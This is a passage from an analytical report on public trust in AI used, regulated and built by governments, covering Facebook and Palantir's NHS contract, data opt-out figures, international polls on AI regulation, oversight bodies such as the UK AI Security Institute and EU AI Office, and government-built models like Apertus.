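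Few users left Facebook in 2018, and its daily users worldwide rose from about 1.45 billion early in the year to 1.52 billion at the end. People who had lost trust in its handling of data kept using it, probably because their friends were there. A company's user numbers can therefore be as misleading a measure of trust as a benefits office's caseload.

Distrust of one company also did not extend to the whole industry. In the American poll of June 2018, Facebook scored far below the other firms on AI, while "tech companies" in general scored well above the federal government. People can blame one firm and still trust its competitors. A tax authority has no competitors, so someone who stops trusting it may stop trusting "the government", though she may equally blame the current ministers and regain her trust when they leave office.

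Companies might therefore lose trust faster than states, with the loss spreading less widely, but two state failures and one corporate failure, each measured with different questions, cannot establish that. The harms also differed, since Facebook users lost control of some data while Dutch parents lost their savings. None of these surveys tracks recovery well. Americans' confidence in large technology companies has kept falling in Gallup's polls since 2020, but by then people had many other reasons to doubt them.

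### When the state buys from a company

Blame is harder to assign when a public body runs a system that a company supplies. In the second survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 83% of UK respondents were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI, while 59% were concerned about welfare AI. Only 3% had no view on the data sharing. The share worried that police facial recognition would pass their information to third parties rose from 38% to 56% in two years.

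The 83% figure does not show how much of the concern is about companies, because some respondents may dislike any sharing of their records, or any use of them for AI. The researchers did not ask how people would feel if the data went to a university or another ministry.

Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute writes in Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted* (2025) that people worry more about AI that checks welfare claims or predicts cancer when a private company produces it than when government bodies, charities or academics do. She draws on the institute's research but gives no figures. In the visa experiment by Horvath and colleagues, a private developer made people only 5 points less likely to choose a system, which suggests a modest effect. Parker traces the concern to the power, profits and motives of technology companies. One participant doubted that large companies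 using health data "have the patients' best interests at heart", which in Mayer's terms is a doubt about benevolence.

Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a survey of 1,279 UK adults in May 2026, in which 47% supported the NHS working with research organisations, 42% with drug companies and 35% with technology companies. The profit motive cannot fully explain the lower support for technology companies, because drug companies also seek profit. People may see more clearly why a drug company needs medical data, or they may know less about what technology companies do for the NHS.

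These results look inconsistent with the Melbourne study, which found that people in advanced economies trusted big technology companies slightly more than government. The difference may arise because patients do not choose their hospital's supplier.

### Palantir and the NHS

Palantir is an American data company known for its work for the US military and intelligence agencies. In November 2023 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, awarded a group led by Palantir a contract to build and run the Federated Data Platform. *Palantir and the NHS*, by the doctors' campaign group EveryDoctor, describes the platform as linking hospital information such as waiting lists, operating theatre schedules and discharge plans. Because the platform mainly connects records, the dispute over it is better evidence about trust in a supplier than about trust in AI.

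The NHS contract with Palantir is worth up to £330 million over seven years. NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists a first term to March 2027 and possible extensions to March 2031. According to EveryDoctor, the NHS owns the data but Palantir keeps the rights to the software. People who stop trusting Palantir therefore cannot expect the NHS to keep using the same system without the company.

Government mistakes then added to the doubts about Palantir. In June 2026 the minister for health innovation, Preet Kaur Gill, told MPs she was "very sorry" that NHS England had given the National Data Guardian, the official who advises on patient data, wrong information about access to the platform. She called it a documentation error that had not weakened the safeguards, according to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026). In July NHS England admitted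 that its paperwork had failed to disclose that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data, as Stan (2026) reported in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*. The word "hid" in the headline implies intent, but NHS England admitted only a failure to disclose.

Parliament's health committee urged the government to replace Palantir in the "interest of public confidence", Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir* reports. Gill's successor, James Frith, wrote in a letter of 21 August that he was concerned about mistrust of Palantir and its effect on people's willingness to share data with the NHS. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, reports that Frith thought this mistrust was also eroding health professionals' support for the platform.

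On 16 November the government nevertheless extended the contract by two years, to 2029. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said that the search for a new supplier would start in the second half of 2027. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that he did not say whether Palantir could bid. An independent review of the platform, led by Imperial College London, will deliver its final report in 2029, when the government should have almost finished choosing the next supplier.

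In the letter, Frith blames mistrust of the company, an explanation that suits a minister. But patients who read the news that summer learned both that Palantir staff could see identifiable records and that NHS England had not disclosed it, so their reaction could reflect distrust of either. In the Kenyan experiment, a county government gained no trust by working with a respected company. The NHS case suggests that a public body can lose trust by working with a distrusted company, though without a comparison group nobody can say how much.

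### What patients did

Patients in England can use the national data opt-out to tell the NHS not to use their confidential information for research and planning, without affecting their own care. Opt-out counts are a rare kind of evidence in research on trust because they record what millions of people did instead of what they told a pollster. *GPDOO numbers* (2026), from the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, collects the official figures. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* page gives the count for November 2024, and Understanding Patient Data gives the latest rate.

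| Date | People opted out | Share of patients registered with a GP |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 (earlier form of the opt-out) | 1,228,832 | 2.2% |
| July 2018 | 1,602,910 | – |
| 2021, after the plan to collect GP records | – | about 5.4% |
| November 2024 | 3,619,104 | 5.40% |
| March 2025 | about 3,464,000 | 5.6% |
| 31 May 2026 | – | 5.62% |

The number of people opted out falls between the last two counts while the share rises, probably because the November 2024 count includes people who have died. Opt-outs stay on record after death, but NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* leaves out the dead. The rates are therefore safer to compare than the counts. Some of the early growth came from NHS Digital converting older opt-outs into the new form, which it did until November 2018 (NHS Digital, 2021).

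Nearly all the later rise came in 2021, when the NHS planned to collect records from every GP practice for planning and research. The government then dropped the start date. NHS Digital's *Secretary of State letter to general practice* promised that collection would begin only when patients could have uploaded data deleted, the NHS had cleared the backlog of opt-outs, a secure research environment was ready, and a campaign had made patients more aware of the scheme.

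Palantir's arrival had a much smaller effect. Frith's letter gives about 20,000 extra opt-outs when the NHS announced the platform in 2023, and about 60,000, roughly 0.1% of England's population, in the four months to August 2026. The rise in 2021 was more than 25 times the second figure. It followed a plan by the NHS itself, though critics of that plan also feared that companies would get the data. Frith says the rate before 2021 was below 1%, which cannot be right, because the 1.6 million opt-outs of July 2018 were about 2.8% of 57 million people.

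Opt-out numbers are also a poor measure of opposition to Palantir because the opt-out does not cover the platform, as a health minister told Parliament in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *NHS*). Patients who opted out in protest removed their records from medical research but left them on Palantir's system. The National Data Guardian explained the limits of the opt-out in a statement in June, but removed that passage on 28 July as outside the statement's scope (National Data Guardian, 2026). A more direct protest is a legal objection to the platform under data protection law. By late September 44,000 people had filed one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palantir NHS data platform*), which is under 0.1% of the population.

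### What opt-out figures can show about trust

The 5.62% opt-out rate does not show that the other 94% trust the NHS with their data. In the May 2026 survey, 36% of people did not know that they could opt out and another 21% were unsure. Some who do know will find the form too much trouble. medConfidential, which wants more people to know about the choice, says that when pollsters neutrally describe the current data rules, the share who say they would opt out approaches half. Saying so is easier than doing it, but if even a quarter of them followed through, the rate would roughly double.

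Many people also wrongly believe they have opted out. In the same survey, 27% thought they had, nearly five times the official rate. The official rate covers only England and the survey covered the whole UK, but that cannot explain so large a gap. Most of that 27% are therefore probably still sharing their data.

That mistake undermines some of the survey's findings. Understanding Patient Data reports that 64% of people who have opted out are confident that the NHS has strong protections for their data, compared with 52% overall, and concludes that they want control more than they oppose data use. But at most about one in five of these people can actually have opted out. Some of the rest may be confident because they think their data is already out of reach.

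The same survey shows that far fewer people opt out than say they might. A third of respondents remembered news about Palantir. Of these, 41% said it made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said it did not. If only a tenth of that 41% had opted out, they would have made up more than 1% of adults, at least ten times the rise that Frith reported. The news barely affected support for using patient data, with 35% saying it made them more supportive and 33% saying it did not. People can evidently approve of research on medical records and still want to keep their own away from a particular company.

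Official publicity also affects opt-out rates. England has a second opt-out, which stops data from leaving a GP practice and would have been the more effective protection in 2021, but NHS England publicised only the national one. According to medConfidential, the national rate more than doubled that year, while the GP rate rose by about a quarter, from 2.59% to 3.3%. Part of the national rise therefore reflects which opt-out officials directed worried patients to. medConfidential takes the 3.3% figure from NHS monitoring of GP practices. It is less certain than the national rate because the government does not record the number of GP opt-outs centrally, as it told Parliament in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*.

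Doctors can also influence how many people opt out. Pulse's *BMA to urge GPs to promote data opt-outs* reports that the doctors' union would support GPs in reminding patients of their rights if it saw evidence of improper use of data. A rise in opt-outs after such a campaign would partly reflect trust in doctors, since patients would be acting on their advice.

Opt-outs record a loss of trust better than a recovery. Patients can reverse their choice at any time, but someone whose worries fade has little reason to change the setting. The rate has stayed between about 5.4% and 5.6% since 2021, which could mean that those patients still distrust the NHS with their data or that most of them have stopped thinking about it. The published data don't include patients' reasons, so they can't show which. *NHS national data opt outs* (Tazare and colleagues, 2024) examined the 2021 rise with only totals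 by traits such as age, sex and region. The most informative changes in the record are sudden ones just after a particular announcement, and the largest of these followed a decision by the state.

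## Trust in the bodies that oversee AI

People who trust a regulator believe that its officials will find out what companies and ministries do with AI, and will step in when something goes wrong. This differs from the trust patients place in the NHS when they share their records, because the NHS uses the data itself.

### How many people trust governments to regulate AI

Ipsos polled 23,216 adults online in 30 countries in March and April 2025. An average of 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from a research institute at Stanford University. Trust was lowest in the United States, at 31%, and highest in Singapore, at 81%.

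*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries from spring 2025. Outside the United States, it covered more than 28,000 people, nearly all interviewed by telephone or face to face. In the median country, 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not.

The two surveys almost agree on the typical country, but they disagree widely about particular ones.

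| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos, %) | Trust their country to regulate AI effectively (Pew, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 40 | 64 |
| India | 65 | 89 |
| Hungary | 33 | 56 |
| Germany | 49 | 70 |
| Britain | 39 | 57 |
| United States | 31 | 44 |
| Spain | 55 | 55 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 74 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 |
| Mexico | 67 | 50 |
| Argentina | 61 | 33 |

Of the 21 countries in both surveys, 14 have a higher figure in Pew's survey. One likely reason is that Pew asked about the country while Ipsos, like Pew's own 2026 poll of Americans, asked about the government. Timing cannot explain the difference in the United States, because Pew and Ipsos questioned Americans during the same fortnight.

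The wording does not explain why Italians, Mexicans and Argentines score lower in Pew's survey. The sample may be the reason in Mexico. Ipsos (2026) describes its Mexican respondents as more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and better-off people tend to be more trusting. But it regards its Argentine and Italian samples as representative of adults under 75, so something else must explain those gaps. The United States has the least trusted government in the Ipsos poll, but in Pew's survey Greeks, Argentines, Brazilians, Italians and Japanese all trust their own country less than Americans do.

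Trust also varies with party support and enthusiasm for AI. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. In Greece, 51% of those more excited than concerned about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those more concerned than excited.

Ipsos dropped the question about government from its 2026 survey of 23,532 adults in 32 countries, but kept one about companies. On average, 47% trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data, and 43% did not. The share who trusted them was 34% in the United States, 37% in Britain and 52% in Singapore. The 2025 figures for governments concern a different task, so comparing the two does not measure a gap in trust. Still, the 29-point difference in Singapore suggests that people can trust a regulator much more than the companies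 it regulates.

Pew also found that a median of 53% trusted the European Union (EU) to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Five years after Brexit, Britons trusted the EU (56%) about as much as their own country (57%). Greeks trusted the EU more than their own country (38% versus 22%), but Indians trusted it far less than theirs (44% versus 89%).

People's trust in the EU to regulate AI seems to reflect their general opinion of the EU more than their knowledge of its AI law. Among Poles, 61% of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Germany, 43% of people who liked the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of those who disliked the party.

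### Why people who doubt their government still want it to regulate

Support for regulation is high even where trust is low. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people across the 47 countries they surveyed thought AI regulation was needed. India was the only country without a majority, at 48%. Most people in Greece therefore want regulation, although only 22% trust their country to do it effectively. Americans show the same combination. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, in which 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far.

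Much of the public's doubt about government oversight of AI may come from expecting regulation to be too weak. Someone who expects Congress to do nothing will say she has little confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and pollsters will count her as distrustful, even though she wants the government to do more.

People also compare government oversight with leaving companies to themselves. Someone who thinks officials would catch two dangerous products in ten, and companies on their own only one, has little confidence in either but still has a good reason to want officials involved. In a poll of 1,928 UK adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute in late 2025, 51% said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) also reports that 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's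 needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, so many people must doubt both the companies and the government.

Distrust can create demand for rules, because outside controls such as regulation let people cooperate without trust. The economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer found in 2010 that people in low-trust countries want more government intervention even when they know that their government is corrupt. Their data did not cover AI, but the Melbourne results fit their finding. Among people on high incomes, who trust AI most, 54% thought regulation necessary, compared with more than 70% of people on low incomes. Current rules were sufficient according to 69% of people on high incomes and 28% of people on low incomes.

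Support for regulation, however, depends on what people must give up for it. In Parker's account, 89% of UK adults agreed that companies should prove AI products safe before release even if this slows things down, and only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. In an Ipsos survey for Google across 21 countries, cited by Stanford HAI, 58% put advances in science and medicine through AI ahead of protecting industries through regulation, which 41% preferred. Google sells AI, and the Ada Lovelace Institute campaigns for regulation. Each sponsor asked a question likely to produce the answer that suited it, since few people want unsafe products and few would put an industry's interests before a cure.

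### An independent regulator, in two wordings

The Melbourne researchers asked people whether they agreed that each of five kinds of body should regulate AI. Respondents could agree with more than one. The last column leaves out neutral answers.

| Who should regulate AI | Disagree (%) | Neutral (%) | Agree (%) | Agree, among those who took a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 9 | 15 | 76 | 89 |
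| Industry, government and regulators together | 12 | 17 | 71 | 86 |
| The government and/or existing regulators | 14 | 17 | 69 | 83 |
| Industry that uses or develops AI | 18 | 17 | 65 | 78 |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 15 | 21 | 64 | 81 |

An independent regulator had the least support of the five arrangements, one percentage point less than self-regulation by industry. The two shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of respondents agreed with both. Many people seem to want as much oversight as possible, or simply to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. The results show that most respondents accept each arrangement, but are weak evidence of which one they would choose.

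International law may be trusted most because people know that most AI companies are foreign. It may also benefit from being the option that involves the fewest officials. Respondents can think of a minister or chief executive they dislike, but no international AI regulator exists, so few people have a negative opinion of one.

Support for an independent regulator looks much higher in Britain. In Parker's summary of the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, 25 points above the Melbourne figure. Several things could explain the difference.

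Neutral answers may account for much of the difference between the British and Melbourne results. British respondents rated the importance of independent regulation on a scale that ended at "not at all", which only 1% chose. Such scales usually have no neutral point, so people without a firm view tend to choose "fairly important". If the 21% who were neutral in the Melbourne survey had split like the other respondents, support there would have been 81%, and the difference would have been eight points.

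The two questions also differ because "regulated independently" describes a principle, while "a dedicated, independent AI regulator" would be a new institution. Someone could support the principle but oppose the institution, preferring to leave AI in hospitals to the medicines regulator and AI in banks to the financial regulator. Reports of the poll blur this distinction. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* presents the 89% as support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, contrasts independent regulation with letting private companies regulate themselves. A respondent who had only self-regulation in mind as the alternative would find independent regulation easy to support.

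Nationality explains some of the rest, since 80% of British respondents in the Melbourne survey thought regulation was necessary, ten points above the average for all countries. The British poll was also entirely about regulation, so people may have spent several minutes thinking about what could go wrong before they reached this question. Researchers could separate these effects by randomly giving each half of one British sample one of the two wordings.

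The earlier survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute contains a similar contrast. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that over three quarters of people would give the job of checking that AI is safe to the government or to independent regulators "rather than private companies alone". The word "alone" makes the companies' option hard to choose. In the Melbourne survey, which did not use that word, 65% were happy for industry to regulate.

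The British results on powers are probably more reliable than those on institutions, because two surveys a year apart asked different questions and got similar answers. In the earlier survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. In the later one, 89% supported a power to halt harmful tools and 82% supported compulsory safety testing.

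### Who should answer for AI, and to whom

Someone must also explain a bad decision, and someone must be entitled to demand the explanation. Scholars of accountability call them the account giver and the account holder. AI makes both harder to identify. The developer who trained the model, the ministry that bought it and the official who followed its advice all contributed, so each can blame the others. Courts, auditors, legislators and the person affected may all want an explanation, so it is unclear who is entitled to one.

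In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (*Big Data & Society*), Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how legitimate people in China consider different accountability arrangements. Their vignette experiment, with 978 participants, combined three possible account givers with three possible account holders to make nine scenarios. Participants regarded humans as more legitimate than AI systems in these arrangements, and they rated the officials who operate the systems particularly well.

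If participants were spread evenly, about 109 people read each version. That is enough to compare humans with AI systems across all versions, but too few to rank the nine combinations with much confidence. The result still suggests that a benefits office is likely to seem less legitimate if it explains a refused claim automatically, however accurately, than if an official answers for the refusal.

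*Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026) reports three survey experiments with 1,135 people in China. Accountability mattered most to people's sense of legitimacy when an AI decision left them worse off, while effectiveness mattered more when the decision benefited them. A tax office might therefore need to explain a fine much more fully than a quick refund. The finding also fits the Dutch and Australian scandals, in which the people affected faced debts.

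Both studies took place in China, where courts and legislatures are less independent of the executive than in Britain or Germany, so Europeans might well prefer different bodies to hold AI to account. The wish for someone to be accountable seems more widely shared. In the Ada and Turing survey, 65% of UK residents said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. In the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, trust in government fell when people read that they could not properly challenge an AI system's decisions.

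### Three bodies that examine AI models

Britain, the United States and the EU have each created a public body to examine the most capable AI models.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Access to models, as set up | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies | Legal power to demand it |
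| Power to fine companies, as set up | No | No | Yes |
| Nearest measure of public trust (Pew, 2025) | 57% of Britons trust their country to regulate AI | 44% of Americans trust theirs | A median of 54% in nine member states trust the EU |

The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its researchers test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, often before release. It is a research body without regulatory powers, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a launch. It belongs to a ministry that also promotes the AI industry, and it has hired senior staff from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That experience helps the institute understand the models but also gives suspicious citizens reason to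 doubt it.

Labour promised before the 2024 election to bring in binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out an all-encompassing AI bill, as Parker recounts. The Ada Lovelace Institute published its poll the next day.

The **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** also began as an AI Safety Institute, set up under President Biden within the government's standards agency. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. In June 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department renamed it and made it the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. Its new duties included guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Announcing the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained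 of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The body therefore both examines American companies and represents their interests abroad. Its role may grow, since Ipsos noted in June 2026 that the administration might be moving from no regulation to a very hands-on approach.

The **EU AI Office** is part of the European Commission, which created it in 2024. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the voluntary code of practice for such models, but it remained bound by the Act.

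The office is nevertheless part of the Commission and answers to a commissioner who is also responsible for making Europe more competitive in technology. Some of its staff work on promoting AI. Under the Act, a separate and independent authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the EU's own use of AI. It can fine EU institutions, but by no more than €1.5 million.

The public probably knows little about any of the three bodies. The Ipsos, Pew and Melbourne questionnaires do not mention them, so the trust figures in the table concern a country or the EU as a whole. The best indirect evidence is that 83% of people in the Melbourne survey were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Awareness was below 17% in Britain, the United States and Germany, although the AI Act had been in force in Germany for at least three months when the researchers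 asked. People who have not heard of the law are unlikely to know of the office that enforces it.

These bodies are too little known to have a reputation they can rely on, unlike food and aviation regulators, which have decades of safe meals and flights behind them. If a model that the AI Security Institute has tested causes serious harm, most Britons will first hear of the institute when they hear of its failure.

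### Can a state that promotes AI oversee it?

All three bodies belong to governments or institutions that want AI to succeed, and critics argue that this makes their oversight worth little. Ministers who have promised growth and cheaper public services are embarrassed if their own officials find a supplier's model unsafe. The same ministers set the officials' budget and choose their bosses. Officials therefore have a reason to look less hard or to phrase a finding gently, even if nobody tells them to. In February 2025 the British government announced a new name for the AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's models, together with an agreement to explore using those models in public services.

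The argument holds even if every official is honest. Suppose that half of all models are safe. A strict tester passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones, so a model that passes has about a 90% chance of being safe (95 out of 105). A lenient tester passes 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones, so a model that passes has a 61% chance (95 out of 155). A citizen who thinks the tester is equally likely to be strict or lenient should put the chance at 73%. Even if the tester is strict, she has less reason to trust a model it approves because she cannot tell that it is strict.

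American nuclear power offers a precedent. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and licensed its reactors, and critics said it neglected safety. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The conflict of interest has limits. A government that buys AI has some reason to want strict tests, because it also suffers when AI fails. The Dutch cabinet, for example, resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. People may also want their government to promote AI. In the poll that found 84% concerned about favouritism towards the technology sector, fewer than a quarter disagreed that the UK government should prioritise supporting British AI companies. In the OECD's regression, people who trust the government to regulate new technologies also expect more of its own AI, so many of them do not seem to see the two roles as incompatible.

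The usual remedy for distrust of oversight bodies is to make them legally independent. The University of Bristol's policy briefing *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* argues that public bodies are badly placed to regulate AI through their contracts with suppliers. A hospital that needs software soon, for example, is in a poor position to enforce strict terms, and it may not understand the product as well as the seller does. The briefing proposes a separate, adequately funded authority for AI in the public sector, independent of politicians and companies.

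A law can protect the head of a regulator from dismissal, but only while politicians respect it. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed him to remove commissioners only for specific failings. An independent body also needs accurate information, and NHS England failed to give the National Data Guardian accurate information about the Palantir platform.

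Courts are more independent of ministers, and they have stopped governments from using particular systems. In February 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. In August that year the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. But judges act only when somebody brings a case, which usually happens after the harm, as with Robodebt. They can also be wrong, as the highest Dutch administrative court was on childcare benefit.

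Outside testing addresses the problem in the arithmetic above more directly, because a second tester with different loyalties is more likely to challenge a lenient result. In the Melbourne survey, 74% said that assurance by an independent third party would make them more willing to trust an AI system, the lowest figure for any of eight safeguards. The highest, 86%, was for the right to opt out of having one's data used. Respondents may have wondered who would choose and pay the third party. A tester that relies on companies for access can also lose it if its reports displease them, so a tester independent of the state may end up dependent on industry. Legal powers like those of the AI Office would help, since the law could require companies to give access to testers picked by neither the company nor a minister.

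Half of the UK public told the Ada and Turing researchers that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values. Citizen panels are one response to this complaint. In 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU, the Belgian government invited 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss the future of AI in Europe. Such a panel has no commercial or electoral interest in the outcome, but it also has no power, because the government chooses the topic and decides what to do with the advice. Most citizens will never hear about the panel, so it can improve a decision without increasing the wider public's trust.

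Each of these measures makes leniency easier to detect, though none removes the conflict of interest. The nuclear case suggests starting with the easiest one, moving the testers out of the ministry that promotes the industry.

### Low trust and lack of legitimacy

People can have little trust in a regulator and still accept its legitimacy. The Greek figures illustrate this. Greeks who expect their country to regulate AI badly but still want regulation are not disputing the state's authority, and may want it to use that authority better.

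A German might think American officials are the most expert judges of American models and still object to their deciding which models Germans may use, because Germans cannot vote for or sue the people in charge. Only 33% of Germans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in 2025, but the same objection would apply if 80% did. The EU AI Office has a stronger normative claim to authority in Germany because an elected parliament and national governments passed the law it enforces, and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

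The British institute's legitimacy is harder to judge. The institute gives no orders, so it needs less justification than a body that can fine people. But if ministers treated its test results as permission to release a model, it would be making public decisions without a law that defined its task or gave anyone a right of appeal. Its legitimacy would then be in doubt even if every test were sound and most people trusted it.

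Pollsters could ask separately whether a body would do its job well and whether people should obey its decisions even when they disagree. If people doubt that it would do its job well, it needs to perform better, for example by hiring more staff or setting stricter tests. If they don't think people should obey it, the remedy is to change who decides, through a vote, a new law or a treaty. Pollsters have mostly asked the first question. Public demand for regulation suggests that people in most countries would say yes to the second, but it is easier to want rules in general than to accept a ruling that takes away a product they use every day.

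## Trust in AI models built by governments

A government that doubts it can control AI companies could offer the public its own model. Few people have used such models and pollsters have rarely asked about them, so there is less evidence about trust in them than about trust in governments that use or regulate AI.

### Four arrangements

Politicians and journalists use "public AI" and "sovereign AI" for several arrangements, which differ in who trains the model and who is responsible for its mistakes.

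| Arrangement | Example | Who trains the model | Who answers to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public universities train a model | Apertus (Switzerland) | The universities | Whoever runs it, such as a canton |
| A ministry commissions a model or service | Taiwan's language model, South Korea's "AI for Everyone" | Researchers or companies, on the ministry's terms | The ministry, while it pays |
| A public service runs on a company's model | Chatbots on British government websites | The company | The public body that offers the service |
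| The state backs a national company | Mistral (France) | The company | The company |

Apertus and the Taiwanese model are state-built, but users of a government chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model may wrongly assume that model is state-built too.

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released **Apertus** in September 2025. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the whole development process is open, including the training data. Anyone may run the model. The public can also chat with it through a separate organisation, its official international deployer, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents. If a translation gets a date wrong in a residence application, the canton has to correct it, and the universities may never learn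 of the mistake.

**Commissioned models** include one that Taiwan's government funded with more than $7 million to counter models from mainland China, according to *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2024). In a much larger project, South Korea's science ministry invited bids in July 2026 for a free, unlimited chatbot for all 52 million residents, with an agent that finds benefits and files applications. At least half of the service must use domestic models, according to The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*. The ministry planned a full launch by the end of 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the service will be free through 2028, after which private companies will lead it. Koreans may therefore come to trust a public service that a company later runs. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) adds that the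 country has yet to build the capacity to evaluate how such systems affect hiring, credit and public services.

**Some government services already run on companies' AI models.** The UK launched GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about government information, in its government app in May 2026, according to TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*. Early versions ran on OpenAI's models. The government is responsible for such a service but doesn't control how the supplier trains the model.

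Models from national companies are the hardest to classify as government-built or private. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, counts a partnership with a private firm as government work only if the state has enough leverage to put national objectives first. France and Germany have partnered with Mistral and the software company SAP on AI for public administration. France's public investment bank holds a stake in Mistral, but Mistral still answers to all its shareholders.

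### A public assistant next to ChatGPT and Gemini

Jung Youn Lee of Rice University and Joonhyuk Yang of the University of Notre Dame designed the most direct test of demand for a government assistant. They registered a choice experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, with a planned sample of about 5,000 US adults between January and April 2026. Half choose only between private assistants, while the other half also see a public one. Each person makes ten choices and can always pick "None".

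| Feature | ChatGPT or Gemini | Public AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the provider | The brand | "Provided by U.S. Digital Service" or "Sponsored by U.S. Digital Service, Powered by Google and OpenAI" |
| Performance out of 100 | 60, 70, 80 or 90 | 60, 70, 80 or 90 |
| Access | Limited or unlimited | Limited or unlimited |
| Monthly price | $0, $10, $20 or $30 | $0, $5, $10 or $15 |

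Lee and Yang do not appear to have published results by early December 2026, but their study's design lets readers work out what different results would mean.

Suppose that 70% of choices in the private-only group go to ChatGPT or Gemini and 30% to "None", and that 20% of choices in the other group go to the public assistant. It then matters whether those 20 points come from ChatGPT and Gemini or from "None".

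| Invented results (% of choices) | ChatGPT or Gemini | Public assistant | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-only group | 70 | – | 30 |
| Public assistant draws evenly on both | 56 | 20 | 24 |
| It mostly attracts people who had refused the companies | 66 | 20 | 14 |
| It only takes the companies' customers | 50 | 20 | 30 |

A public assistant would reach people whom the companies cannot if "None" fell from 30% to 14%, but if "None" stayed at 30%, it would compete with the companies without bringing anyone new to AI. The experiment probably understates how many refusers a public assistant could win over, because people with no experience of or interest in AI assistants do not take part in the choices.

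The public assistant is described in two ways to test whether people care who builds it. If they prefer the version "powered by Google and OpenAI", they probably want the companies' skill under public control. If they prefer the version described only as provided by the government, they may want independence from the companies, but this is less certain because an agency can provide a model that somebody else built. An earlier plan would have shown each person only one description. Under the revised plan, the same person may see both, which makes the comparison more precise but also draws attention to the difference.

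Three details could mislead readers of the results. The public assistant costs $7.50 a month on average and the private ones $15, so respondents should choose it more often than an equally good private one even if they don't care who provides it. Lee and Yang plan to separate out the effect of price with a statistical model. Respondents also see a performance score for each assistant, so those who accept the score have no reason to doubt that the government can build a good one, though many people would doubt this outside the experiment. Finally, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service in January 2025, so the label uses the agency's old name.

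### Does using an assistant build trust in it?

The nearest American evidence on trust in government-built AI models concerns private assistants. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants and asked them to rank the providers they trusted most. Claude was in the top three for 76% of its users and 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it.

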